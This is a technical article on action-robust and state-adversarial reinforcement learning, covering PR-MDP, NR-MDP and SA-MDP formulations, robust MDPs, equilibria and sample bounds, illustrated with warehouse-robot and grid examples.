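# Action-robust and state-adversarial reinforcement learning

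## Where an adversary can interfere with a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers usually train agents in a simulator and then use them elsewhere. Any difference between the conditions of training and those of use is a deployment shift. Suppose a warehouse robot that learned to carry parcels in simulation runs into a shelf in the real building. Its range sensor may have read two metres when the shelf was one metre away. The reading may have been right, but a worn motor turned the wheel less than the controller commanded. Or the sensor and motor may both have worked, but the aisles are laid out differently from those in the simulator.

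One way to prepare the robot is to train it against an adversary, a second decision maker, normally another program, that picks disturbances to make the agent do badly. Some methods let the adversary alter the agent's observations or actions but not the environment, while others let it build the environment. The three collisions look the same from outside, but training against one cause does not necessarily help with the other two.

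### The decision process and its weak points

The standard model of the robot's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the robot's position and speed), actions (the wheel commands), transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on what it observes.

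A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The return of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the value of a state is the expected return from it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an interpretation of γ from the 1950s, in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and gives no further reward. Under this interpretation, the robot can expect about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. When the transition probabilities are known, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but neither property is guaranteed when there is an adversary.

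*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits one step of the agent's interaction with its environment into separate moments at which an adversary can interfere. If the agent is a robot, the step begins with the robot in its true state. An adversary that can change this state might push the robot half a metre to the left, and everything afterwards, including the sensor reading, follows from the new position. Next, the sensors produce an observation. An adversary can replace this reading without moving the robot, so the policy picks a sensible action for a place where the robot is not. The policy then sends out its action. An adversary can substitute a different action, and the reward and next state will depend on the substitute.

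The environment then draws the next state. An adversary that controls the transition law can change the probabilities of that draw, for example by making the floor slippery. McMahan and colleagues also include attacks on the reward signal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) excludes them because the agent uses rewards only while it learns.

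Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation doesn't alter the true state, so it changes the future only if it changes the agent's decision. A disturbance of the dynamics changes the next state whatever the agent decides, which affects the rest of the episode. They class action changes with the dynamics, since the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, but they add that an adversary with access to the action alone can produce only some of the possible changes to the dynamics. In their example of a self-driving car, altering the steering angle is an action change, while speeding up the surrounding traffic requires control of the transition function.

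The effect of a push also depends on its timing. A robot pushed before it observes its surroundings can react to its new position, but one pushed after it has chosen an action acts on outdated information. An adversary that generates environments typically acts earlier, choosing a layout or a set of physical parameters before the episode starts. Each such configuration is called a level.

### Limits on the adversary

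An adversary that could set every wheel command could drive a robot into a shelf whatever policy the robot followed, so every formulation restricts the adversary. The most general version, from McMahan and colleagues, defines the set of manipulations available to the adversary at each moment, and this set may depend on what has already happened in the step. The usual restriction is a single number, the perturbation budget.

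In the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the main formulation for altered observations, the adversary's budget is ε, the largest distance allowed between the true reading and the false one. With ε = 0.1 metres, a true reading of 2.0 metres can become anything from 1.9 to 2.1. For actions, the budget is α. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), α is the probability that the adversary's action replaces the agent's. In the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), it is the adversary's share in a blend of the two actions.

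Finding the best attack is easier than finding the best defence. McMahan and colleagues show that when the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, whose states record how far the current step has got and whose actions are the permitted manipulations. The attacker moves four times per step, so its discount factor is the fourth root of γ. Standard planning or learning algorithms then find the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The defender has to choose a policy in advance that holds up against the best attack on it. If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Without observation attacks, the best defence among memoryless policies can be computed efficiently.

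### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

The oldest way to write down doubt about the environment is the robust MDP, which dates back to at least 1973. It replaces the single transition law with a set of possible laws and judges each policy by the worst member. In symbols, with R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under law P, the agent solves

max over π of ( min over P in the set of R(π, P) ).

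Researchers often picture the inner minimum as the move of an opponent called Nature.

Most of the theory assumes that the set is rectangular. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the stricter and more common form, the agent hedges against an adversary that picks the worst transition probabilities for each state and each action separately, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes it. Suppose the robot's wheels slip with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. A rectangular set allows a slip probability of 0.2 on one floor tile and 0 on the next, or 0.2 for left turns and 0 for right turns on the same tile. A set that required one slip probability for the whole building would not be rectangular. A looser form, s-rectangularity, still treats each state separately but lets the set link the transition probabilities of different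 actions within a state.

The assumption makes the problem solvable one state at a time. For each action, the algorithm finds the permitted probabilities with the lowest expected value, and then it takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

v(s) = max over a of ( min over permitted p of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] ).

Repeating this update converges to the robust values. For sets that are not rectangular, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. However, assuming rectangularity makes the model less realistic. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), which develops an alternative, calls rectangular sets quite conservative, because in many applications a few common factors drive the transitions in all states, as when a wet floor affects both left and right turns.

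A small example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much depends on when the adversary chooses and what it has seen. A robot stands at a junction with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1, the other to a room that gives 0. After visiting either room, the robot goes back to the junction. The adversary decides which door leads to which room. With γ = 0.9, a robot that knew the good door would get a return of 4.74.

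- If the adversary fixes the doors once, the robot can toss a coin on the first visit, remember what it found, and choose correctly ever after. It secures 4.29.
- If the adversary can swap the doors at every visit, before the robot chooses, memory is worthless. The best policy tosses a coin every time and gets 2.37.
- If the adversary can swap them after it sees the choice, the robot always enters the empty room and gets 0.

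The last case is (s, a)-rectangular. An environment generator that sets a level once per episode resembles the first case, and an adversary that intervenes at every step resembles the other two.

### Who commits first, and what the adversary optimizes

In all these cases the adversary's gain is the agent's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as one in which a leader commits first, knowing how the follower will respond, and the follower then makes its best reply.

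The order can change the result. Here are the agent's payoffs in a two-by-two game from *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022), with its one free parameter set to one half:

| | Agent plays A | Agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays X | 0 | −1/2 |
| Adversary plays Y | −1 | 0 |

If the agent has to commit to one action, B is the better choice, and the adversary answers with X, for a payoff of −1/2. If the adversary commits first, the agent can always choose an action that gives a payoff of 0. Randomization removes this dependence on who commits first. In the Nash equilibrium, the agent plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of −1/3 against either row. The agent can announce these probabilities without lowering its average payoff, as long as the adversary cannot see which action is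 drawn.

For robust MDPs, Grand-Clément proves that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the order in which the agent and adversary commit does not affect the value. The order does not matter for any closed (s, a)-rectangular set, even if the agent never randomizes, because the adversary already picks the worst outcome for each action and gains nothing by seeing the policy first. For s-rectangular sets, the same result requires the set to be convex (to contain every mixture of its members) and the agent to be able to randomize.

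These conditions do not hold for neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, observe that the return is not a well-behaved function of the network's parameters, so the value generally depends on whether the agent or the adversary moves first. They argue that the right target is then the Stackelberg equilibrium with the agent as leader, since developers fix a policy before it faces deployment conditions. This is hard to dispute as a description of deployment, but a given training algorithm may not reach that equilibrium, and Huang and colleagues themselves settle for a local version of it.

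The adversary's objective matters as much as the order of play. Most adversaries minimize the agent's return, but an adversary can instead maximize the agent's regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent gets there. In one level, for example, a wall might seal off the goal, so the best possible return and the agent's return are both 0. In another, the best possible return might be 10 and the agent's return 3. An adversary that minimizes return picks the sealed level, from which the agent can learn nothing, while one that maximizes regret picks the other level, where the regret is 7.

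An adversary can minimize the agent's return or maximize its regret, the gap between that return and the best achievable one. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train the agent with minimax regret, on levels that expose its largest avoidable losses. They trace the two objectives to Abraham Wald's maximin and Leonard Savage's minimax regret, older rules for decisions under ignorance. Huang and colleagues allow objectives in between by giving their adversary a weighted sum of the agent's loss and the best achievable return. Putting all the weight on the loss gives the low-return adversary, and equal weights give the regret adversary.

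### Worst cases for changes that nobody intends

Training against a worst case is useful even when nobody is trying to defeat the robot, as when a motor wears out or aisles are rearranged. If a policy earns at least 50 under the worst law in a set, it earns at least 50 under every law in the set and under any random mixture of them, whatever caused the change. Engineers therefore don't need to know how likely each change is. Domain randomization uses no adversary and draws physical parameters at random for each episode. It trains for a good average and, as Dennis and colleagues note, doesn't guarantee performance in any particular hard configuration.

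The bound can also hold when engineers estimate the transition probabilities from data. If they make the set large enough to contain the true probabilities with a probability of 95%, the robust policy's return meets the bound with a probability of at least 95%. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise.

Preparing for an adversary makes an agent cautious, which can lower its return. A robot that prepared for doors that swap at every visit always chooses by coin toss and earns 2.37, even in a building where the doors never move and it could have earned 4.29 by using memory. Schott and colleagues describe how the policy drifts toward choosing all actions with equal probability as the set of changes it prepares for grows to cover almost anything. There is no bound for changes outside the set, so a robot with a guarantee against small errors in its range sensor has none against a new floor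 plan.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can establish what the ideal solution of a formulation guarantees in every MDP that meets its assumptions, but it may not show that training finds that solution. A certificate is a computed lower bound on one trained policy's performance under any attack within a stated budget. An attack experiment can show that a policy fails, but an attack that does no harm may simply be weak. A comparative test evaluates many trained agents under the same set of changes and can show whether training against one kind of change helps against another, at least on the tasks tested. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested robust training methods under 273 configurations of disturbance and found that the kind of change a method claims to address did not reliably predict where it did well.

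## Proofs about adversaries that change actions

When an adversary changes actions, the warehouse robot knows where it is and chooses a sensible command, but its motors carry out something else. The adversary does not change the sensors or the building. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) formally defines two versions of this problem, the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP.

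Both start from an ordinary MDP with finitely many states, in which rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The agent follows a policy π and the adversary a policy π̄. In the PR-MDP, a biased coin decides at each step whose action the environment receives, so the executed action follows the mixture

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

In the NR-MDP, both players contribute to every step. If the agent draws a and the adversary draws b, the environment receives

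x = (1 − α) a + α b.

This only makes sense for actions that can be averaged, such as wheel speeds. In both models, the value of a policy is its expected return against the worst π̄, and the optimal robust policy maximizes this value.

Suppose a robot's wheel speeds range from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1. In the PR-MDP, a command of 1 has a 90% chance of being carried out unchanged on each step and a 10% chance of being replaced by the adversary's choice, which can be full speed in reverse. In the NR-MDP, a command of 1 always produces a speed between 0.8 and 1. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to sudden pushes and the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force.

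### Why a takeover leaves the agent's choice simple

Write q(s, a) for the value of executing action a in state s when the states that follow are worth v:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′).

In the PR-MDP, the expected value of a step is 1 − α times the q-value of the agent's action plus α times the q-value of the adversary's. Each term contains only one player's choice, so the Bellman operator, which updates the value of every state, splits into a maximum and a minimum:

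(Tv)(s) = (1 − α) max over a of q(s, a) + α min over b of q(s, b).

The rest of the proof by Tessler and colleagues follows from this split. Applying T to any two value functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its size, so repeated updates converge to a single function v*, the value of the game. The agent secures v* by taking an action with the highest q-value in each state. Choosing randomly among actions would give an average of their q-values, which can't exceed the highest one, so some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. By the same reasoning, the adversary has an optimal deterministic policy that always picks an action with the lowest q-value. Neither player's choice affects the other's best reply, so the value is the same whichever player commits first, even if neither may randomize.

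At each step, the agent therefore picks the action it would pick if that action were certain to be executed. The possibility of a takeover affects this choice only through v, the value of the states the action leads to. In a task with a single decision, α has no effect on the best action. A PR-MDP agent learns to avoid states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, but it does not learn to choose actions that would still work well if slightly altered.

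Take a robot with two routes to a loading bay, which picks its route before it sets out and does not discount rewards. The cliff route pays 10 after two steps, but a takeover at either step sends the robot over the edge, which costs 50 and ends the episode. The inland route pays 6 in total over four steps, and each takeover costs 1. With α = 0.1, the last step of the cliff route is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4,

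and one step earlier the route is worth

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−50) = −1.4.

The inland route is worth 6 − 4 × 0.1 = 5.6. Without an adversary the cliff route would win by 10 to 6.

For any α, the cliff route is worth 60(1 − α)² − 50 and the inland route 6 − 4α. The two are equal near α = 0.035, so the robot switches to the inland route once the adversary takes over more than about one step in 28. Choosing α too high can lower the robot's return. If the true takeover rate is 0.01, a robot that prepared for 0.1 goes inland and earns 5.96 on average, while the cliff route would have earned 8.81. Choosing α too low is worse here, since a robot that prepared for 0.01 takes the cliff route and earns −1.4 on average if the true rate is 0.1. Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that engineers supply only α rather than a whole set of models, but their theorems take α as given.

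### The robust MDP behind the PR-MDP

A takeover can also be described as doubt about the environment. If the adversary follows π̄, the agent's action a in state s leads to s′ with probability

(1 − α) P(s, a, s′) + α P^π̄(s, s′),

where P^π̄(s, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ when the adversary acts. The expected reward mixes in the same way. Letting π̄ range over all policies produces a set of possible environments, and Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is the robust MDP over this set. The reward and the transition have to come from the same π̄. An adversary that could combine the reward of one bad action with the transition of another would be stronger than the one in the PR-MDP.

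Every environment in the set is a mixture of outcomes that the robot's own actions could have produced, which limits the physical changes the set can represent. The adversary's part of the mixture is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so the outcomes of different actions in a state cannot vary independently. In the terms of the previous section, the set is s-rectangular but not (s, a)-rectangular. An agent facing an s-rectangular set may have to randomize. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) mentions work that identifies extra conditions under which a deterministic policy is still optimal, including a characterization through saddle points, which are pairs of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The PR-MDP has such a saddle point in every state because the most damaging takeover is the same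 for every action of the agent.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, describe what the budget covers in another way. Whatever the adversary does, the distribution of executed actions stays within total variation distance α of the agent's policy, so the probability of any set of actions changes by at most α. For a deterministic policy, the converse also holds. Takeovers could produce any fault that leaves the chosen action intact with probability at least 1 − α in every state, so the robot's guarantee covers those faults too.

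### Computing the equilibrium by turns

When the transition probabilities are known, Tessler and colleagues compute v* with soft policy iteration, which repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Hold the agent fixed, find the adversary's most damaging action in each state, and move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards it.

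If v_k is the value after round k, the largest error over all states shrinks at a guaranteed rate:

‖v_k − v*‖ ≤ (1 − η + γη) ‖v_{k−1} − v*‖.

With η = 1, the adversary switches straight to its most damaging actions, and the error bound is multiplied by γ each round. The bound shrinks more slowly with smaller steps. If γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999 and the bound takes about 693 rounds to halve, compared with 69 when η = 1. Tessler and colleagues expect small steps to tolerate computational errors better, but leave the proof to future work.

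The values approach v* from above, because in every round the agent has the best reply to an adversary that is not yet the worst one. A developer who stops early will therefore overestimate the agent's robust performance. The convergence proof also works with the roles swapped, where the adversary computes a full best reply and the agent takes the partial step. Each v_k is then the worst-case value of the agent's current policy, which is the number a developer would want. Neither version of the proof applies to neural networks, because they can't carry out these steps exactly. Tessler and colleagues describe their deep-learning algorithm, AR-DDPG, as a heuristic.

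### When the adversary has a share in every action

In the NR-MDP, a single q-value depends on both players' choices, so the maximum and the minimum no longer separate:

(Tv)(s) = max over distributions of a of ( min over b of E[ q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ] ).

Consider a task with one state, actions between −1 and 1, a reward of |x| and α = 1/2, so that x = (a + b)/2. If the agent always plays the same a, the adversary answers with b = −a and the reward is 0. If the agent instead plays +1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward is

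½ × (1 + b)/2 + ½ × (1 − b)/2 = 1/2

whatever b is. The agent can't do better than this, since an adversary that plays 0 holds every action to a reward of at most 1/2.

Tessler and colleagues use the reward x² to prove that randomizing can guarantee more than any fixed action. A fixed action guarantees at most (1 − 2α)² for α up to 1/2 and 0 for larger α, while the coin toss guarantees (1 − α)². At α = 0.1, these guarantees are 0.64 and 0.81, so restricting the agent to fixed actions lowers its guaranteed reward by about a fifth.

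The example depends on these rewards being convex, meaning that their graphs bend upwards. Suppose instead that the reward is concave, rising with speed up to x = 0.5 and then falling steeply because faster driving throws the parcel off. For a concave reward, the average of several commands does at least as well as a random choice among them, against every b, so the agent has no reason to randomize in a one-state task. With α = 0.1, an NR-MDP robot leaves a margin for error by commanding a speed of about 0.44, so that the adversary's share can push it up to the limit but hardly past it. A PR-MDP robot leaves no such margin and commands exactly 0.5 for any α below 1.

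The NR-MDP is also harder to solve. In policy iteration, the adversary's update requires solving a small max-min game in every state, whereas the PR-MDP requires only a minimization. Kim (2026) shows that an approximately optimal adversarial action lies at a corner of the hypercube of permitted actions, so one can evaluate all the corners in parallel and take the worst instead of training an adversary. The hypercube has 8 corners for a robot with three motors and 131,072 for one with 17. The worst action is exactly at a corner if q is linear or concave over the adversary's range, but otherwise it can lie in the interior. For example, with the reward |x| and α = 1/2, the most damaging reply to a = 1/2 is b = −1/2.

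Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the blend with a bounded push. Their adversary adds a perturbation δ to the agent's action, with no coordinate larger than a fixed limit. The push has the same range for every command, whereas in an NR-MDP with α = 0.1 the adversary can lower a command of 1 by 0.2 but can move a command of 0 by only 0.1. Nie and colleagues evaluate a policy π directly against its worst adversary with the update

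(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E over s′ of ( min over δ of E over a′ drawn from π of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ).

Repeating this update provably converges to the policy's worst-case values, and alternating it with policy improvement provably converges to an optimal policy. As in the NR-MDP, each improvement involves a max-min problem. The deep-learning versions only approximate the worst δ, using gradient descent, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them.

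### What the adversary has seen when it moves

In the update of Nie and colleagues, the minimum over δ is outside the average over a′, so the adversary knows the state and the agent's policy but not the action the agent has just drawn. Tessler and colleagues make the same assumption in the NR-MDP. The coin toss in the |x| example depends on this assumption, because an adversary that saw the action could answer +1 with −1 and −1 with +1, making the reward 0 either way.

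| What the adversary knows | Agent plays a fixed action | Agent plays +1 or −1 at random |
|---|---|---|
| The state and the policy | 0 | 1/2 |
| The drawn action as well | 0 | 0 |

The general rule comes from the position of the minimum. Let f(a, b) be the value of a step and p(a) the probability that the agent draws a. Against an adversary that moves without seeing the draw, the agent can secure

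max over p of ( min over b of Σ p(a) f(a, b) ).

Against one that sees it, the agent can secure

max over p of ( Σ p(a) × min over b of f(a, b) ).

The second expression is a weighted average of one number per action, so the agent does best by putting all the weight on the action with the highest number. A random policy therefore has no advantage over the best deterministic one.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in an NR-MDP may have to be random, while McMahan and colleagues conclude that an agent gains nothing by randomizing against action attacks. Both results are correct, but they assume different orders of moves. In the model of McMahan and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the action after the agent has drawn it.

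The order makes no difference in the PR-MDP, because the worst takeover is the same whatever the agent was about to do. It also makes no difference in either model when the agent is deterministic, because an adversary that knows the policy can work out the action from the state. An algorithm that trains a deterministic policy for an NR-MDP, as AR-DDPG does, therefore searches for the value in the lower row of the table and gives up the extra value that randomization offers against disturbances that can't react to the command.

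Grand-Clément describes the same distinction for robust MDPs in general. A robust MDP with an (s, a)-rectangular set is equivalent to a game in which the players take turns. The agent moves from state s to an intermediate state (s, a), where the adversary picks the transition law. If the set is convex and s-rectangular, both players in the equivalent game choose at once. For discounted returns, both games have optimal strategies that need no memory. The PR-MDP guarantee therefore also holds against an adversary that can use the full history of the episode.

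However, memory can help the agent if the adversary must follow a fixed rule, as in the earlier example of doors that never move. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) determines when a robust Bellman equation gives the correct value, across 36 combinations of what each side may remember, whether the agent may randomize, and which sets the adversary chooses from. The equation always gives the correct value if the adversary can respond to each action separately, but it can fail for a deterministic agent if the adversary makes one choice for the whole state.

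In the |x| example, suppose the adversary picks one b and never changes it, and the agent can see its rewards. The agent plays +1 once, works out b from the reward of (1 + b)/2, and then plays +1 if b is positive and −1 otherwise. It earns at least 1/2 on every later step without randomizing. The Bellman equation for deterministic policies gives a value of 0, which is far too pessimistic in this case. A constant force on a motor is more like this fixed b than like an opponent that chooses again at each step.

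### Finding a defence by working backwards

McMahan and colleagues can find the best defence by backward induction because deterministic defences suffice against an attacker that sees the action. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. It also assumes that the agent observes the true state and that the attacker can't falsify this observation. The attacker's budget is a set B(s, a) of permitted replacements for action a in state s, with no limit on how often the attacker may use them.

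The algorithm starts at the last step, where there is no future to consider, and works back to the first. If the attacker simply wants to minimize the agent's return and can only alter actions, the value of state s at step h is

V_h(s) = max over a of ( min over a† in B(s, a) of [ r_h(s, a†) + Σ P_h(s, a†, s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ] ).

For each step and state, the algorithm tries every action with every permitted replacement, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. If the attacker has a goal of its own, the algorithm finds the attacker's best reply to each action and breaks ties by assuming the reply that hurts the agent most. McMahan and colleagues have a similar result for discounted tasks without a final step, provided the attacker aims to minimize the agent's return. Neither result covers false observations, which make the problem NP-hard.

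Their demonstration uses a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of 20 steps. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it enters or stays in the opposite corner. Entering a lava cell gives a reward of −20. The attacker can interfere only in two regions, near the other two corners. Without an attack, the ordinary optimal policy has a return of 3. But its path runs through one of these regions, where an attacker that replaces its actions can force it into the lava repeatedly, reducing its return to −160. Backward induction examines at most 20 × 100 × 5 × 5 = 50,000 combinations of step, state, action and replacement. It finds a path between the two regions that has a return of 3 even under the strongest attack.

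The defence has no drawback in this grid because a safe path of the same length happens to exist. If the attacker could replace any action anywhere, the algorithm would still return the optimal defence, but that defence would be of little use. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise improving attack detection, which narrows the set of replacements an attacker will risk.

### How many episodes a robust policy takes to learn

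Soft policy iteration and backward induction both need the transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues study an agent that has to learn them from experience, in a PR-MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. Their Bellman equation is the split from before, with a separate value for each step:

V_h(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q_h(s, a) + α min over b of Q_h(s, b),

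Q_h(s, a) = R_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s, a, s′) V_{h+1}(s′),

with V_{H+1} = 0 after the last step. They prove again, for this setting, that a deterministic optimal policy exists and that the order of commitment doesn't matter.

Their algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), trains in a simulator and simulates the takeovers itself. It keeps a high and a low estimate of every Q-value, and the gap between them narrows with more visits. The agent's policy picks the action with the highest high estimate, so it tries actions that might turn out well. The simulated adversary picks the action with the lowest low estimate, and the simulator executes that action with probability α. For each episode, the algorithm outputs a policy and an interval. With high probability, the interval contains both the optimal robust value and the worst-case value of that policy, so its lower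 end is a certificate for takeovers at rate α. This guarantee applies only to problems small enough to store in a table.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, ARRLC needs on the order of SAH³/τ² episodes to come within τ of the optimal robust value, plus a term of order S²AH³/τ that is the smaller of the two once τ is below about 1/S. Liu and colleagues also bound the regret, which in learning theory is the sum, over all K training episodes, of the gap between the optimal robust value and the worst-case value of the policy in use. This differs from the regret that an environment generator maximizes. For large K, the regret grows no faster than √(SAH³K), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average gap per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

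A PR-MDP is a two-player game, so algorithms that learn such games in general could also solve it. Liu and colleagues compare their bounds with those of two such algorithms, Nash-VI and V-learning:

| Method | Episodes needed (leading term, without logarithms) |
|---|---|
| ARRLC | SAH³/τ² |
| Nash-VI | SA²H³/τ² |
| V-learning | SAH⁵/τ² |
| Model-free variant of ARRLC | SAH⁵/τ² |
| Lower bound for an ordinary MDP | SAH³/τ² |

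With five actions and 20 steps, as in the grid above, the bound for Nash-VI is 5 times that of ARRLC, and the bound for V-learning is 400 times as large. ARRLC's bound is smaller than Nash-VI's because only one player's action reaches the environment in the PR-MDP, so the learner needs to estimate only one value per action. In a general game, it has to estimate a value for every pair of actions, one from each player. This simplification isn't available in the NR-MDP, where the outcome depends on the blend of the two actions, and the bounds of Liu and colleagues don't apply there. The model-free variant of ARRLC doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, and its bound is larger by a factor of H².

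The last row of the table gives the lower bound for ordinary learning, which is the PR-MDP with α = 0. No algorithm can beat this bound on every ordinary MDP, and ARRLC matches it up to logarithms for any α. In the final version of the paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that robustness to takeovers requires no additional samples. The match doesn't make ARRLC optimal at each α. At α = 1, the agent's choices have no effect and there is nothing to learn, yet the upper bound is the same.

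## Proofs about adversaries that change observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the SA-MDP as an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary picks a state ŝ from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ). The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s. With a budget of ε, B(s) contains every state within ε of s.

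An adversary that changes observations can only trigger actions that the policy already takes in response to some observation, whereas one that replaces actions can force any move. In the lava grid of McMahan and colleagues, an attacker that falsifies observations has to find a false position at which the policy would choose the harmful move. False observations in the same two regions reduced the return to −100, compared with −160 for replaced actions. An agent that behaves the same way regardless of its observations is immune to this attack, but it gets little reward in most tasks.

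### The worst attack on a fixed policy

Against a fixed policy π, the adversary again has an ordinary MDP to solve. Its actions are the states it may show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. When it shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

The adversary therefore needs neither randomness nor memory. With q(s, a) computed from V as before, Zhang and colleagues compute the policy's worst-case value by repeating the update

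(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) q(s, a).

The update converges for the same reason as the one for the PR-MDP, and its limit is the policy's exact worst-case value.

Improving the policy is harder. In a PR-MDP, the agent can pick the best action for each state separately, but in an SA-MDP it has to choose based on what it observes. With ε = 0.1 metres, a reading of 2.0 metres can come from any true distance between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the robot has to use the same rule for all of them. Changing its response to one reading changes the value of every state that the adversary can show as that reading, and some of those values may fall while others rise.

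### A task in which no policy is best in every state

Zhang and colleagues prove that this conflict can be unavoidable, using a task with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99. The adversary may show any state as any other. The transition probabilities in their appendix contradict the rewards and values they give there. Those values need the following rules:

| State | Action A1 | Action A2 |
|---|---|---|
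| S1 | Stay, reward 0 | Move to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | Stay, reward 1 | Move to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | Stay, reward 1 | Move to S1, reward 0 |

Without an adversary, the best policy takes A2 in S1 and A1 in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show S1 as S2, and both S2 and S3 as S1, so that the agent takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing.

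| Policy | Value of S1 | Value of S2 | Value of S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, worst attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A1, worst attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2, worst attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

There are eight deterministic policies. Six of them use both actions, and the adversary can reduce the value of any of these to 0 by triggering the unrewarded action in every state. Always taking A1 is worse than the coin flip in S1, and always taking A2 is worse in all three states. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip in every state. As in the NR-MDP, randomizing helps because the adversary has to move before the agent draws its action.

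Even if random policies are allowed, no policy is best in every state. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must always choose A1, whatever it sees, because the adversary can show it anything. But an agent that always chooses A1 never leaves S1 if it starts there, so it earns 0 instead of the 50 it would earn by flipping a coin.

The coin flip isn't a particularly good compromise, either. The adversary can make observations useless by showing S1 at every step, so for any memoryless policy, some agent that ignores its observations and takes A1 with a fixed probability p does at least as well in all three states. With p = 0.9, the three states are worth 60.7, 65.9 and 63.4, all more than under the coin flip. With p = 0.99, they are worth 42.8, 85.1 and 71.1. A higher p keeps the agent in S2 and S3 for longer but delays its escape from S1. The best p is about 0.9 for an agent that starts in S1 and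 exactly 1 for one that starts in S2 or S3.

### Ranking policies by where episodes start

If no policy is best in every state, a developer has to decide which states matter most. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) weights each state by the probability that an episode starts there. It calls a policy robust if it maximizes the weighted average of the worst-case values. It proves that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find it. A policy's value changes continuously with the agent's and the adversary's probabilities, so its worst-case value changes continuously with the agent's probabilities. The set of possible policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum.

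In the three-state task, the best policy depends on the starting state. If every episode starts in S2, the agent should always take A1, for a return of 100. If every episode starts in S1, it should take A1 about 90% of the time, for a return of 60.7. If all three starts are equally likely, always taking A1 is again best, with an average return of 66.7, although it earns nothing in a third of the episodes. The guarantee covers the average over the assumed starting states, and it can become worthless if episodes start elsewhere in deployment.

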